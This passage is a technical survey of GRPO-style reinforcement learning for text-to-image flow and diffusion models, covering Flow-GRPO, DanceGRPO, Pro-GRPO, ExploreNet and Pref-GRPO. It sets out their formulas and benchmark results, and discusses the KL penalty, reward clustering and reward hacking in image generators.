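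$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2 \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 = \frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{a}{2}\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Substituting the formula for $\sigma_t$ gives the second form. In it, the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The penalty therefore keeps fine texture much closer to the reference model than it keeps layout.

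The match between the samplers is exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfectly trained network. In practice, 40 random steps gave images that looked the same as those from 40 deterministic steps, while 10 random steps caused colour drift and blurred details. Reward training also weakens the guarantee of a match, because the formula for $\nabla\log p_t$ assumes a velocity learned by flow matching, which reward training changes. Only experiments can therefore show whether the gains carry over to the deterministic sampler.

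### One training iteration

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a bench left of a bear". The generator draws 24 different starting noises and takes ten random steps from each. The program stores every intermediate image and the probability of every step. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Flow-GRPO's set-up uses 48 groups, or 1,152 images in all.

The reward model then scores the finished images. Suppose that all 24 contain a bench and a bear, but only six have the bench on the left. Those six earn full marks and the other 18 earn partial credit. When a group contains only two reward values and a share $p$ of the images gets the higher one, the advantages are

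$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Here $p$ is a quarter, so the six good images get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, however much the partial credit is worth. If only one image had the right arrangement, its advantage would be 4.80. Training therefore reinforces rare successes strongly, but a group in which no image has the right arrangement gives no information about it.

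To update the generator, the program goes through the 240 stored steps. At each step, the current generator uses the stored noisy image to predict a mean for the next one. The program uses this mean to calculate how probable the stored next image is now, divides that by the stored probability to get the likelihood ratio, clips the ratio and multiplies it by the advantage. It also runs the reference model on the same noisy image to calculate the KL penalty. All ten steps of a good image get the same advantage of 1.73, whether or not they helped to put the bench on the left. The program then uses the gradient to update the generator's LoRA weights, and the updated generator samples the next batch.

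Clipping does not work quite as intended here. The average ratio drifts below 1 during training, so limits placed evenly around 1 no longer restrain both directions equally. This explanation comes from work on a later method, GRPO-Guard, as described in a survey of GRPO by a separate team, Liu and colleagues.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, using 24 Nvidia A800 processors and images of 512 by 512 pixels. They generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which they kept for testing. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, although the 10-step images were visibly worse. It works because the advantage depends only on how the images in a group compare, and all of them are generated with the same reduced number of steps. Using five steps did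 not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it.

The first reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from the benchmark's templates and removed any that matched a test prompt with the objects in a different order. They also weighted the mix towards the generator's weak points, so that 7 of every 17 prompts were about position and none asked for a single object. GenEval scores rose on all six skills:

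| Skill | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the other models in the comparison, scored 0.84. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, later tested the released generator and got almost the same result, a rise from 0.64 to 0.94.

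Such a large gain on prompts built from the benchmark's own templates could reflect narrow training on those templates, but further tests provide partial evidence against this. A generator trained on 60 kinds of object improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds it had not been trained on. After training on groups of two to four objects, accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48, still far below the 0.95 on the standard counting test. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly.

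Training with the text reward on 20,000 prompts similar to "A sign that says …" raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 on 1,000 test prompts of that form. Training on PickScore raised the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31.

Liu and colleagues also tried simpler ways to use the same groups, such as fine-tuning on the best image, weighting images by reward, or training on the best and worst images as a preference pair. Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed all of them. Preference pairs came second when the generator that supplied the images was updated during training. Reward weighting did not improve the generator over time.

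### Training with and without the KL penalty

To test the effect of the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues repeated each run without it. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks. In the table, "task result" is GenEval accuracy, text accuracy or PickScore on the task's own test prompts. UnifiedReward is another learned preference model.

| Training | Task result | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
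|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

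Without the penalty, GenEval training greatly reduced image quality. DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward roughly halved. With the penalty, DeQA ended at 4.01, and scores from all three preference models rose. Text training followed the same pattern, with a smaller loss of quality. Even with the penalty, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell slightly in both tasks.

The comparison in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* suggested that the penalty merely delays reward hacking, but here equal GenEval scores came with very different picture quality. The ceiling on the GenEval reward may be part of the reason. Once a picture shows four giraffes, further changes cannot raise the reward, and the penalty favours the correct pictures closest to what the reference model would have made. A preference reward has no such ceiling, so the generator can keep increasing it by moving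 further from the reference model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stopping early would, but it makes training longer, and they still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

Training on PickScore without the penalty made the images converge on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly the same picture for a prompt. This problem doesn't show in the table, where every quality metric, including DeQA, ended above the untrained generator's. With the penalty, the images stayed varied and PickScore was only 0.1 points lower.

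The quality metrics did not detect the collapse, partly because most of them, like PickScore, were trained on human judgements of pictures and are likely to favour the same style. DeQA is less closely related, but it measures damage, and a clean picture in the favoured style has none. All of the metrics also score one image at a time, so none could detect the loss of variety. Liu and colleagues judged variety only by eye, though Zhang and Liu later measured it in the released generators.

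The penalty protects variety only indirectly. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that it acts on the predicted velocities, while variety is a property of the finished images. It can therefore penalise a change in the path from noise to image even when the range of finished images stays the same.

### How much noise to add

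Liu and colleagues tested the noise level $a$ on the text task. At 0.1, there was too little exploration and the reward rose slowly. Raising the level to 0.7 made training faster, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no added benefit. Still higher levels ruined the images, and the reward fell to zero. Training then failed because the model can't learn from a group whose scores are all equal.

### DanceGRPO

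Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong independently developed *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same kind of random sampler and group comparison. They applied it to older diffusion models and video as well as to flow-matching image generators.

Their most important change was to start all 12 candidates for a prompt from the same noise. Different starting noises had led to reward hacking and unstable training in video. With a shared start, every difference within a group comes from the random steps, so a candidate can't score higher just because it had a better seed. However, the candidates also vary less, since the seed strongly affects layout. They also trained on a random 60% of the steps to save time, and used a noise strength $\sigma_t$ of 0.3 because higher values sometimes left visible noise in the images after training.

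Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference to performance in their tests. But in their sample images, different seeds give similar pictures after training, much as they did in Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without the penalty. If they judged performance mainly by reward, their tests would not have shown the penalty's effect on variety.

Instead, they combined rewards. Training the FLUX generator on the preference model HPS-v2.1 alone raised its HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and the pictures took on an "oily" look. Adding a reward for CLIP similarity between picture and prompt gave a smaller HPS gain, to 0.343, but raised GenEval to 0.687. Rewards on different scales are hard to add fairly, so Xue and colleagues normalised each one within the group and added the resulting advantages.

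### Faster and better-targeted training

He and colleagues showed why giving every step the same advantage is wasteful. They made only one step random at a time and measured how much the final PickScore varied. The variation was greatest in the first three steps and close to zero near the end. But when they worked out how strongly each step affects the weights under Flow-GRPO's noise formula, they found a factor of

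$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-t)}{t}}$$

With equal steps, this is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$, so the steps that matter least to the reward cause the largest updates.

TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each step's update by its noise strength, $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, which cancels the imbalance. It also follows the deterministic sampler up to a chosen step, splits into six random branches, and finishes each branch deterministically, so any difference in reward between the branches must come from that step. A group of 24 images contains six branches from each of four starting noises, and the method compares only branches that share a starting noise.

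TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval in about 2,000 training steps, compared with about 5,600 for Flow-GRPO, and reached 0.97 after 3,800. The reweighting accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score after 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching added about five points, and the comparison by starting noise added about two. Comparing by training steps somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since branching at every step requires extra sampling, but it also did better than Flow-GRPO on PickScore for the same computing time.

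*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made each update faster. Its sampler is random only within a window of four steps out of 25, and only those four contribute to training. The window starts at the noisy end and moves towards the clean image. On FLUX, an iteration took about 150 seconds, compared with 291 for DanceGRPO. Training DanceGRPO on only four steps was just as fast, but its ImageReward score fell from 1.436 to 1.335, while MixGRPO reached 1.645. A version that keeps the window on the first steps and uses a faster deterministic sampler for the rest took 83 seconds and scored 1.624. ImageReward was one of the training rewards, so the scores are stronger evidence of efficient optimisation than of better pictures. Li and colleagues expect reward hacking late in training when the reward model is weak.

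*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (September 2026), which proposes a way to assign credit to parts of the image, gives reason for more caution about the gains. It compared several methods using the same group size and number of groups. Flow-GRPO scored 0.92 on GenEval after 4,800 training steps, TempFlow-GRPO 0.94 after 3,000, and the paper's own method 0.95 after 1,800. DiffusionNFT, which does not need the probabilities of individual sampling steps, reached 0.94 after 1,700.

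Methods of that last kind are now the fastest. Passaro and colleagues cite reports of training up to about 50 times faster than with step-by-step probabilities, and their own method was 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO. One version blends each finished image with fresh noise and applies the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighted by the image's advantage. This is close to the reward weighting that failed in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably because Liu and colleagues used only positive weights, whereas an advantage is negative for a below-average image and pushes the generator away from it. These methods don't need Flow-GRPO's random sampler, but they still depend on comparing images within a group.

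## Why differences among candidates matter: Pro-GRPO and ExploreNet

Comparing candidates within a group helps only if their scores differ, since equal scores make every advantage zero. Pro-GRPO and ExploreNet both try to widen the differences. Pro-GRPO generates extra candidates and drops those with middling scores, while ExploreNet learns where to add noise so that the scores spread out.

### How much a group contributes

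For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the exact size of the update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They were writing about language models, but the formula uses nothing specific to text. Let $s_i$ be the change in the weights that makes candidate $i$ more likely, and suppose that $k$ of the $G$ candidates succeed. Then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{success}} - \bar s_{\text{failure}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

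The bracket is the average change that favours the successes minus the average change that favours the failures, so training moves the generator towards whatever the successes share and the failures lack. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For 24 candidates it is 0.50 if half succeed, 0.43 if six do and 0.20 if only one does. A lone success has a large advantage (4.80), but it is one image among 24, and the whole update is less than half the size of the update from an evenly split group. The formula describes the first update from each batch, before clipping takes effect, and leaves out the KL penalty.

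If each candidate succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ candidates contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For 24 candidates, that is about 1.5% at $p = 0.16$ but 62% at $p = 0.02$. Bigger groups help only slowly. At $p = 0.02$, it takes 149 candidates to bring the chance below 5%. A group also gives no signal when every candidate succeeds, which happens with probability $p^G$, so prompts that the generator has mastered stop contributing too. Bay and Yearick applied both formulas to a language model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. Groups of eight would give no signal on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 on 17%.

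DanceGRPO starts all candidates in a group from the same noise, which makes them less independent. If that noise leads to a bad layout, all of them may fail, so groups without a success will be more common than the formula predicts.

Most image rewards are less strict than this. Zhang and Liu note that the GenEval reward in Flow-GRPO's code averages separate credits for the number of each object, its colour and its position relative to another object. So pictures with better colours can earn a higher reward even when no picture in the group is fully correct. But the credit for position is all-or-nothing, so the no-success formula still applies to that part of the reward. Even a plain threshold can work if enough images pass it. Xue and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a reward of 1 for images that scored above 0.28 on the preference model HPS-v2.1 and 0 for the rest, and training still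 raised the reward.

### Which kinds of variety count

Many pictures can fit a prompt like "a market at dusk". The candidates can differ in composition, light and detail, and a preference model can rank them on all of these. The generator can therefore learn more from such a prompt than from one that leads to nearly the same picture every time.

However, varied candidates help only if the reward scores them differently. Suppose the prompt asks for three clocks and the reward comes from an object detector. The candidates might show clocks on a station wall, in a repair shop and on a beach, but if every picture has three clocks, they all get full marks. Every advantage is then zero, so the group is as useless for training as 24 copies of the same image.

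*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for language models. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a model's typical outputs, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly during training, even if the reward model ranks outputs accurately. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. The spread of scores also depends on the model being trained, since that model produces the outputs. For instance, a reward for legible lettering might give widely varied scores to a weak generator's candidates but nearly equal scores to a strong generator's.

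### Reward clustering

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced Pro-GRPO in *Expand and Prune*. They generated 24 candidates for a prompt and found that many had scores close to the group's mean, a pattern they call reward clustering. These candidates have small advantages and contribute little to the update, but take as much compute to generate and train on as the others.

They also argue that the advantages of clustered candidates vanish as the group's variance shrinks. They define a candidate as clustered if its score lies within $\delta$ standard deviations of the mean, and derive

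$$|A_i| = \frac{|R_i - \mu|}{\sigma + \epsilon} \le \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\sigma + \epsilon} \le \delta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bound is correct, but the conclusion does not generally follow from it. A candidate half a standard deviation above the mean has an advantage of about 0.5 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.01, because the division removes the scale.

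The constant makes a difference only when the spread is tiny. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives the total of the squared advantages in a group:

$$\sum_i A_i^2 = (G-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers the total by only 2%, and the total doesn't drop to a quarter until the standard deviation falls to 0.0001. Above that level, the greater danger is instead that trivial gaps are magnified, which is the problem Pref-GRPO addresses.

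The claim does hold for a different version of the formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), which builds on Flow-GRPO, the Flow-GRPO code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group with a tenth of the batch's spread then has advantages about a tenth of the usual size. Ge and colleagues matched Flow-GRPO's settings, so their experiments may have used this version, although their paper gives the other one. With batch-wide division, spread matters even more than in Bay and Yearick's formula, because the update grows with $\sigma^2$. A group with one success in 24 gives an update 16% as large as an evenly split group's, compared with 40% when dividing by each group's own standard deviation.

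### Keeping the highest and lowest scores

Ge and colleagues address this by training only on the subset of a given size whose rewards have the largest variance. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the same rule for language models in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. They proved that the highest-variance subset always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest, because swapping a chosen candidate for an unchosen neighbour further from the subset's mean cannot lower the variance. A program therefore only needs to sort the rewards and try each possible split between highest and lowest.

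Suppose eight candidates score 0.10, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, and the method keeps four. The four with the largest variance are 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, whose standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.21 for all eight. If each set uses its own standard deviation, the top candidate's advantage falls from 1.93 to 1.37. Its share of the update still rises by about 40%, because the average is over four images instead of eight.

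On maths problems, Xu and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing candidates at random, spacing them evenly across the range of scores, or keeping only the best. With it, training reached ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Xue and colleagues had tried something similar with images, training on the top eight and bottom eight of 16, 64 or 256 candidates. Larger pools made the reward rise faster per update, but the extra sampling took a lot of compute, so they made the technique optional.

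Ge and colleagues found that training on 12 candidates selected from 24 gave a higher PickScore than training on all 24 or on a random 12. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of spread more directly in *ExploreNet*. They trained three generators, each on eight of 16 candidates per prompt: the eight with the smallest spread of rewards, a random eight, or the eight with the greatest spread. The reward was GenEval2, a successor to GenEval in which a vision-language model answers a separate question about each requirement in the prompt. On held-out prompts, the three generators scored 0.258, 0.386 and 0.465 respectively. The original generator scored 0.238, so training on the smallest-spread groups barely improved it. The greatest-spread groups also gave the best result on seven of the eight other metrics. Each condition had only one training run, but the gaps on GenEval2 are large.

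### Stopping candidates early

Selecting candidates after scoring wastes the work of finishing the rejected ones. Pro-GRPO drops them while they are still noisy. At a checkpoint, it uses the predicted velocity to jump straight to a rough clean image,

$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

and scores this preview with the reward model. It keeps the subset of previews with the largest variance and stops generating the others. In the main version, Pro-GRPO starts 48 candidates, cuts them to 24 at step 5 of 10 and to 12 at step 7, and trains on the 12 finished images.

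Pro-GRPO takes about 324 sampling steps per prompt, compared with 480 for finishing all 48 candidates and 240 for Flow-GRPO's group of 24. It therefore samples more than Flow-GRPO, and its savings come from training on 12 images instead of 24.

After training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Pro-GRPO reached a PickScore of 24.01, compared with 23.32 for Flow-GRPO. Ge and colleagues also report a speed-up of 1.26 times, which seems too low because their counts of arithmetic operations imply a ratio of 1.35. They may have written the 26% saving as a multiple. Either way, the speed-up is based on operation counts, not measured training time. A lighter version, which starts with 24 candidates and cuts them to 16 and then 12, scored 23.72. This version is fairer to compare with Flow-GRPO, which also starts with 24 candidates, and its score suggests that selection accounts for more than half of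 the gain.

Held-out metrics also improved. On DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 1.30 under Flow-GRPO to 1.40 under Pro-GRPO, and the aesthetic score rose from 5.91 to 6.05. GenEval, which is less closely related to PickScore, rose only from 0.719 to 0.726. Ge and colleagues report no human comparisons and no measure of within-input diversity. The "trajectory diversity" in their title refers to a spread of rewards, so a group of images that look much alike can still count as diverse.

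The timing of the cuts matters because early previews predict the finished image poorly, as the ReFL experiments had found. Ge and colleagues compared three schedules on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, training on HPSv2.1. PickScore, which was not used in training, was 21.71 with cuts at steps 10 and 20, 21.86 with cuts at 20 and 30, and 22.08 with cuts at 30 and 40. Larger starting pools brought diminishing returns, with little difference between 48 and 64 candidates.

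### What bias does selection introduce?

A policy gradient estimates how to raise the average reward of the generator's typical samples, but the samples left after selection are no longer typical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the distribution of training examples and may be unsuitable where training must strictly follow the model's own distribution.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the bias is mild. The selection rule treats all successes alike and all failures alike, so chance determines which ones it keeps. The average difference between successes and failures stays the same, although the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer images. However, the rule changes the weight of each prompt. The table applies Bay and Yearick's formula to groups of 24 candidates before and after the rule keeps 12.

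| Successes among 24 | Update factor, all 24 | Successes among the 12 kept | Update factor, 12 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.50 |

Selection therefore gives more weight to prompts where either success or failure is rare. This may be useful, but it is a different objective from raising the average success rate.

With a preference reward, the effect is harder to predict. An image can score among the highest in a group of 48 because it is good, because the reward model is flawed, or both. Sampling more candidates and keeping only the extremes probably gives such flaws more influence. The lowest scores may come from images with obvious defects, in which case the generator learns to avoid defects but not what distinguishes a very good image from a decent one. Ordinary GRPO already gives the most weight to extreme scores, and selection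 strengthens this tendency.

It is unclear from the evidence how serious this is. Li and colleagues also trained on the 12 highest- and 12 lowest-scoring of 48 candidates. This gave a higher GenEval2 score than ordinary Flow-GRPO (0.555 compared with 0.498), but a lower HPSv3 score (8.20 compared with 8.31) and almost the same aesthetic score. Repeated runs of Flow-GRPO differed by more than 0.11 on HPSv3, so the lower score could be due to chance. In the smaller test with 16 candidates, greatest-spread selection gave a higher HPSv3 score than random selection.

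### ExploreNet: learning where to add noise

Li and colleagues developed ExploreNet to produce a wide spread of rewards without discarding any images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates a compressed image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. The latent has 16 channels, each a grid of numbers. Flow-GRPO adds the same amount of noise to every number, but a change in one channel can rearrange the scene while a change in another alters only fine detail.

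ExploreNet is a second copy of the image network. At each step it receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt, and produces an output $u_j$ for every number $j$ in the latent. The program standardises these outputs to get $\tilde u_j$ and converts them into noise scales:

$$s_j = \exp\big(\text{clip}(\tilde u_j, -1, 1)\big), \qquad x_{t-h} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\; s \odot z$$

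Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean of Flow-GRPO's next step, $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. Each scale lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Standardising the outputs stops the network from increasing the noise everywhere, because larger scales in some places require smaller ones elsewhere.

The noise network needs a reward of its own, and Li and colleagues use the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_p$ for prompt $p$. They compare it with the other groups in the batch:

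$$B_p = \frac{\sigma_p - \text{mean}(\sigma)}{\text{std}(\sigma)}$$

If a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.20, and this figure averages 0.12 across the groups in the batch with a standard deviation of 0.04, then $B_p$ is 2. Training then makes the noise used in that group more likely. A KL penalty pulls the scales towards 1, Flow-GRPO's setting. The image generator trains on the same candidates in the usual way. The noise network is not used after training, so generating an image takes no more computation than before.

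A wide spread isn't good in itself, since a group with several ruined images also has one. The generator may learn from such a group only how to avoid failures that its normal sampler would never produce. The limits on the scales and the KL penalty make this less likely but don't rule it out.

### ExploreNet's results

Over three training runs each, ExploreNet averaged 0.566 on GenEval2 and Flow-GRPO averaged 0.496, a gain of 14%. ExploreNet was slightly behind for the first 600 updates and then pulled ahead. Each of its updates took 1.25 times as long, but it was still ahead after the same training time. It also did better on the eight other automatic metrics, including GenEval (0.735 against 0.696) and ImageReward (1.28 against 1.11). On a separate benchmark with rule-based checks, the gains came from showing the right objects and placing them correctly, but counting did not improve.

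Three graduate-student volunteers compared images for 72 prompts. They preferred ExploreNet's images to those from Flow-GRPO or the untrained generator 67.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Against Flow-GRPO alone, the figure was 66.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58.6% to 74.1%. They also judged that ExploreNet had changed the content and composition of the untrained generator's images more than Flow-GRPO had.

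This is consistent with how ExploreNet distributed the noise. Li and colleagues disturbed one channel at a time and measured how much the finished picture changed. Across the 16 channels, the change correlated at 0.60 with ExploreNet's average noise scale. Disturbing the channels with the largest scales altered objects, layout and background, while those with the smallest affected only fine detail. The untrained generator showed a similar pattern, so ExploreNet seems to have learned a property the latent already had before reward training.

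Li and colleagues conclude that the placement of noise matters more than its amount. ExploreNet's noise had about twice Flow-GRPO's average variance, so they trained a control with the same variance spread evenly. The control scored 0.437 on GenEval2, below both Flow-GRPO (0.498) and ExploreNet (0.567) in the matching runs, but it beat Flow-GRPO on seven of the eight other metrics. On GenEval, it scored 0.735, between Flow-GRPO (0.692) and ExploreNet (0.745), so adding more noise gave most of the improvement there. The evidence for placement is strong on the training reward and weaker elsewhere, and it comes from one run per method.

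ExploreNet also changes how the generator learns from each candidate, because the program calculates the generator's update as if the noise were uniform. A number in the latent with twice the usual noise therefore gets twice the usual weight in the update, whereas the exact formula would give it half. Some of the gain may come from this extra weight on influential channels rather than from better candidates, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

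### Better candidates or more candidates?

With eight candidates per prompt, ExploreNet scored 0.539 on GenEval2, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.450 with eight and 0.498 with 24. ExploreNet with 24 candidates matched selection from 48, scoring 0.567 against 0.555 with half as many images. Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of candidates, meaning how much the group's rewards differ rather than how good the images look, matters more than the number of candidates.

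Each iteration used 1,536 images, whether in 64 groups of 24 or 192 groups of eight, so the result with eight candidates doesn't mean that training needs a third as many images. The smaller groups covered three times as many prompts. The advantage also depended on the sampler. With ten denoising steps instead of 25, ExploreNet scored 0.427 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.415.

The right group size also depends on the prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 candidates to get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. Eight candidates are therefore nearly enough for the first prompt but give only about half of the possible update for the second.

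## When candidates receive almost the same score: Pref-GRPO

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group with nearly equal scores can affect the generator as much as any other. Researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and other institutions named this problem "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for reward hacking in image training. To fix it, they have a judge compare the candidates in pairs and use each image's share of wins as its reward.

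### Full-sized updates from tiny gaps

Suppose four candidates score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Their standard deviation is 0.00112, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has the same advantages, although its gaps are 200 times as wide. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, people should prefer the top image to the bottom one 50.1% of the time in the near-tied group and 65% of the time in the widely spread one, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference from the advantages.

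The division appears in the gradient as a factor of $1/\sigma$. Let $\Delta r_i$ be candidate $i$'s reward minus the group's mean, and let $s_i$ again be the change in the weights that makes the candidate more likely. Before clipping takes effect, and without the KL penalty, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma}\, s_i \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Delta r_i\, s_i$$

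Because $\sigma$ is calculated from the $\Delta r_i$, they shrink together, and no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for four candidates. *Pref-GRPO* concludes that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$, but that would be true only if the $\Delta r_i$ stayed the same while $\sigma$ shrank. The limit also rules out the warning in *REINFORCE++* (2025), a paper on language models, that near-equal rewards make the advantages explode. Near-equal rewards are harmful because an almost uninformative group gets as much weight as an informative one.

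This matters because reward models make errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the true quality $f_i$ plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. If the errors are independent of quality, their share of the variance in the rewards, and therefore in the advantages, is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 are negligible when true quality varies by 0.2, but they account for half the variance when quality varies by only 0.001. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies language-model agents, derives a related lower bound on the noise in the normalised gradient. For a given amount of reward noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

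Right-or-wrong rewards avoid near-ties because their standard deviation in a group of 24 is either zero or at least 0.20. The standard deviation of preference scores can be just above zero. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 give very similar scores to images made for the same prompt.

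For a generator's pictures to become steadily darker or more saturated, the reward model must consistently favour such images, even if only slightly. Random errors alone would push in different directions in different groups. When the images in a group are otherwise similar, a slight bias towards strong colour can decide their ranking, and normalisation turns that ranking into a full-sized update.

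### Dividing by the batch's spread

One remedy is to change or drop the division by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that three language-model methods differ mainly in how they use this standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO uses it to decide which groups contribute to training. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *CANDOR* reports that Flow-GRPO's code does. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.2, the largest advantage in the near-tied group is 0.0015 / 0.2 = 0.0075, while the largest in the widely spread group is 1.5.

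However, a batch's standard deviation also includes differences between prompts. If scores vary by 0.01 within each group but the groups' averages vary by 0.2, typical advantages are about 0.05 instead of 1, even in groups where the reward model ranks the images correctly. The KL penalty doesn't shrink with the advantages, so it becomes about 20 times as strong relative to the reward.

Some evidence suggests that dividing by the group's standard deviation does harm. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of text when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style model. Removing it made little difference when the reward was free of noise.

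For images, Sun and colleagues compared DanceGRPO, which normalises within the group, with their own method, SLAS. SLAS divides by the batch's deviation and also raises each centred reward to a power:

$$\tilde A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a gap one-tenth the size gets one-hundredth of the weight. Both methods trained FLUX on the same mix of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores. DanceGRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while SLAS raised it to 0.67. SLAS also achieved higher training rewards, so it didn't avoid the damage just by learning more slowly. But with SLAS, counting still fell from 0.74 to 0.64, and results on a separate test with long prompts fell from 69.22 to 68.32 (65.72 with DanceGRPO). Because SLAS changes both the division and the weighting, this comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

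The formula in *Pref-GRPO* divides by the group's standard deviation, but the paper's baselines use Flow-GRPO. If they ran with Flow-GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, near-tied groups had little influence on training, and the illusory advantage cannot be the main reason the baselines' images deteriorated.

### Win rates as rewards

Pref-GRPO keeps the group normalisation and replaces the scores. A pairwise judge looks at two candidates and the prompt and picks the better image. After it has compared every pair, each candidate's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won:

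$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. The advantage formula then uses these win rates like any other reward.

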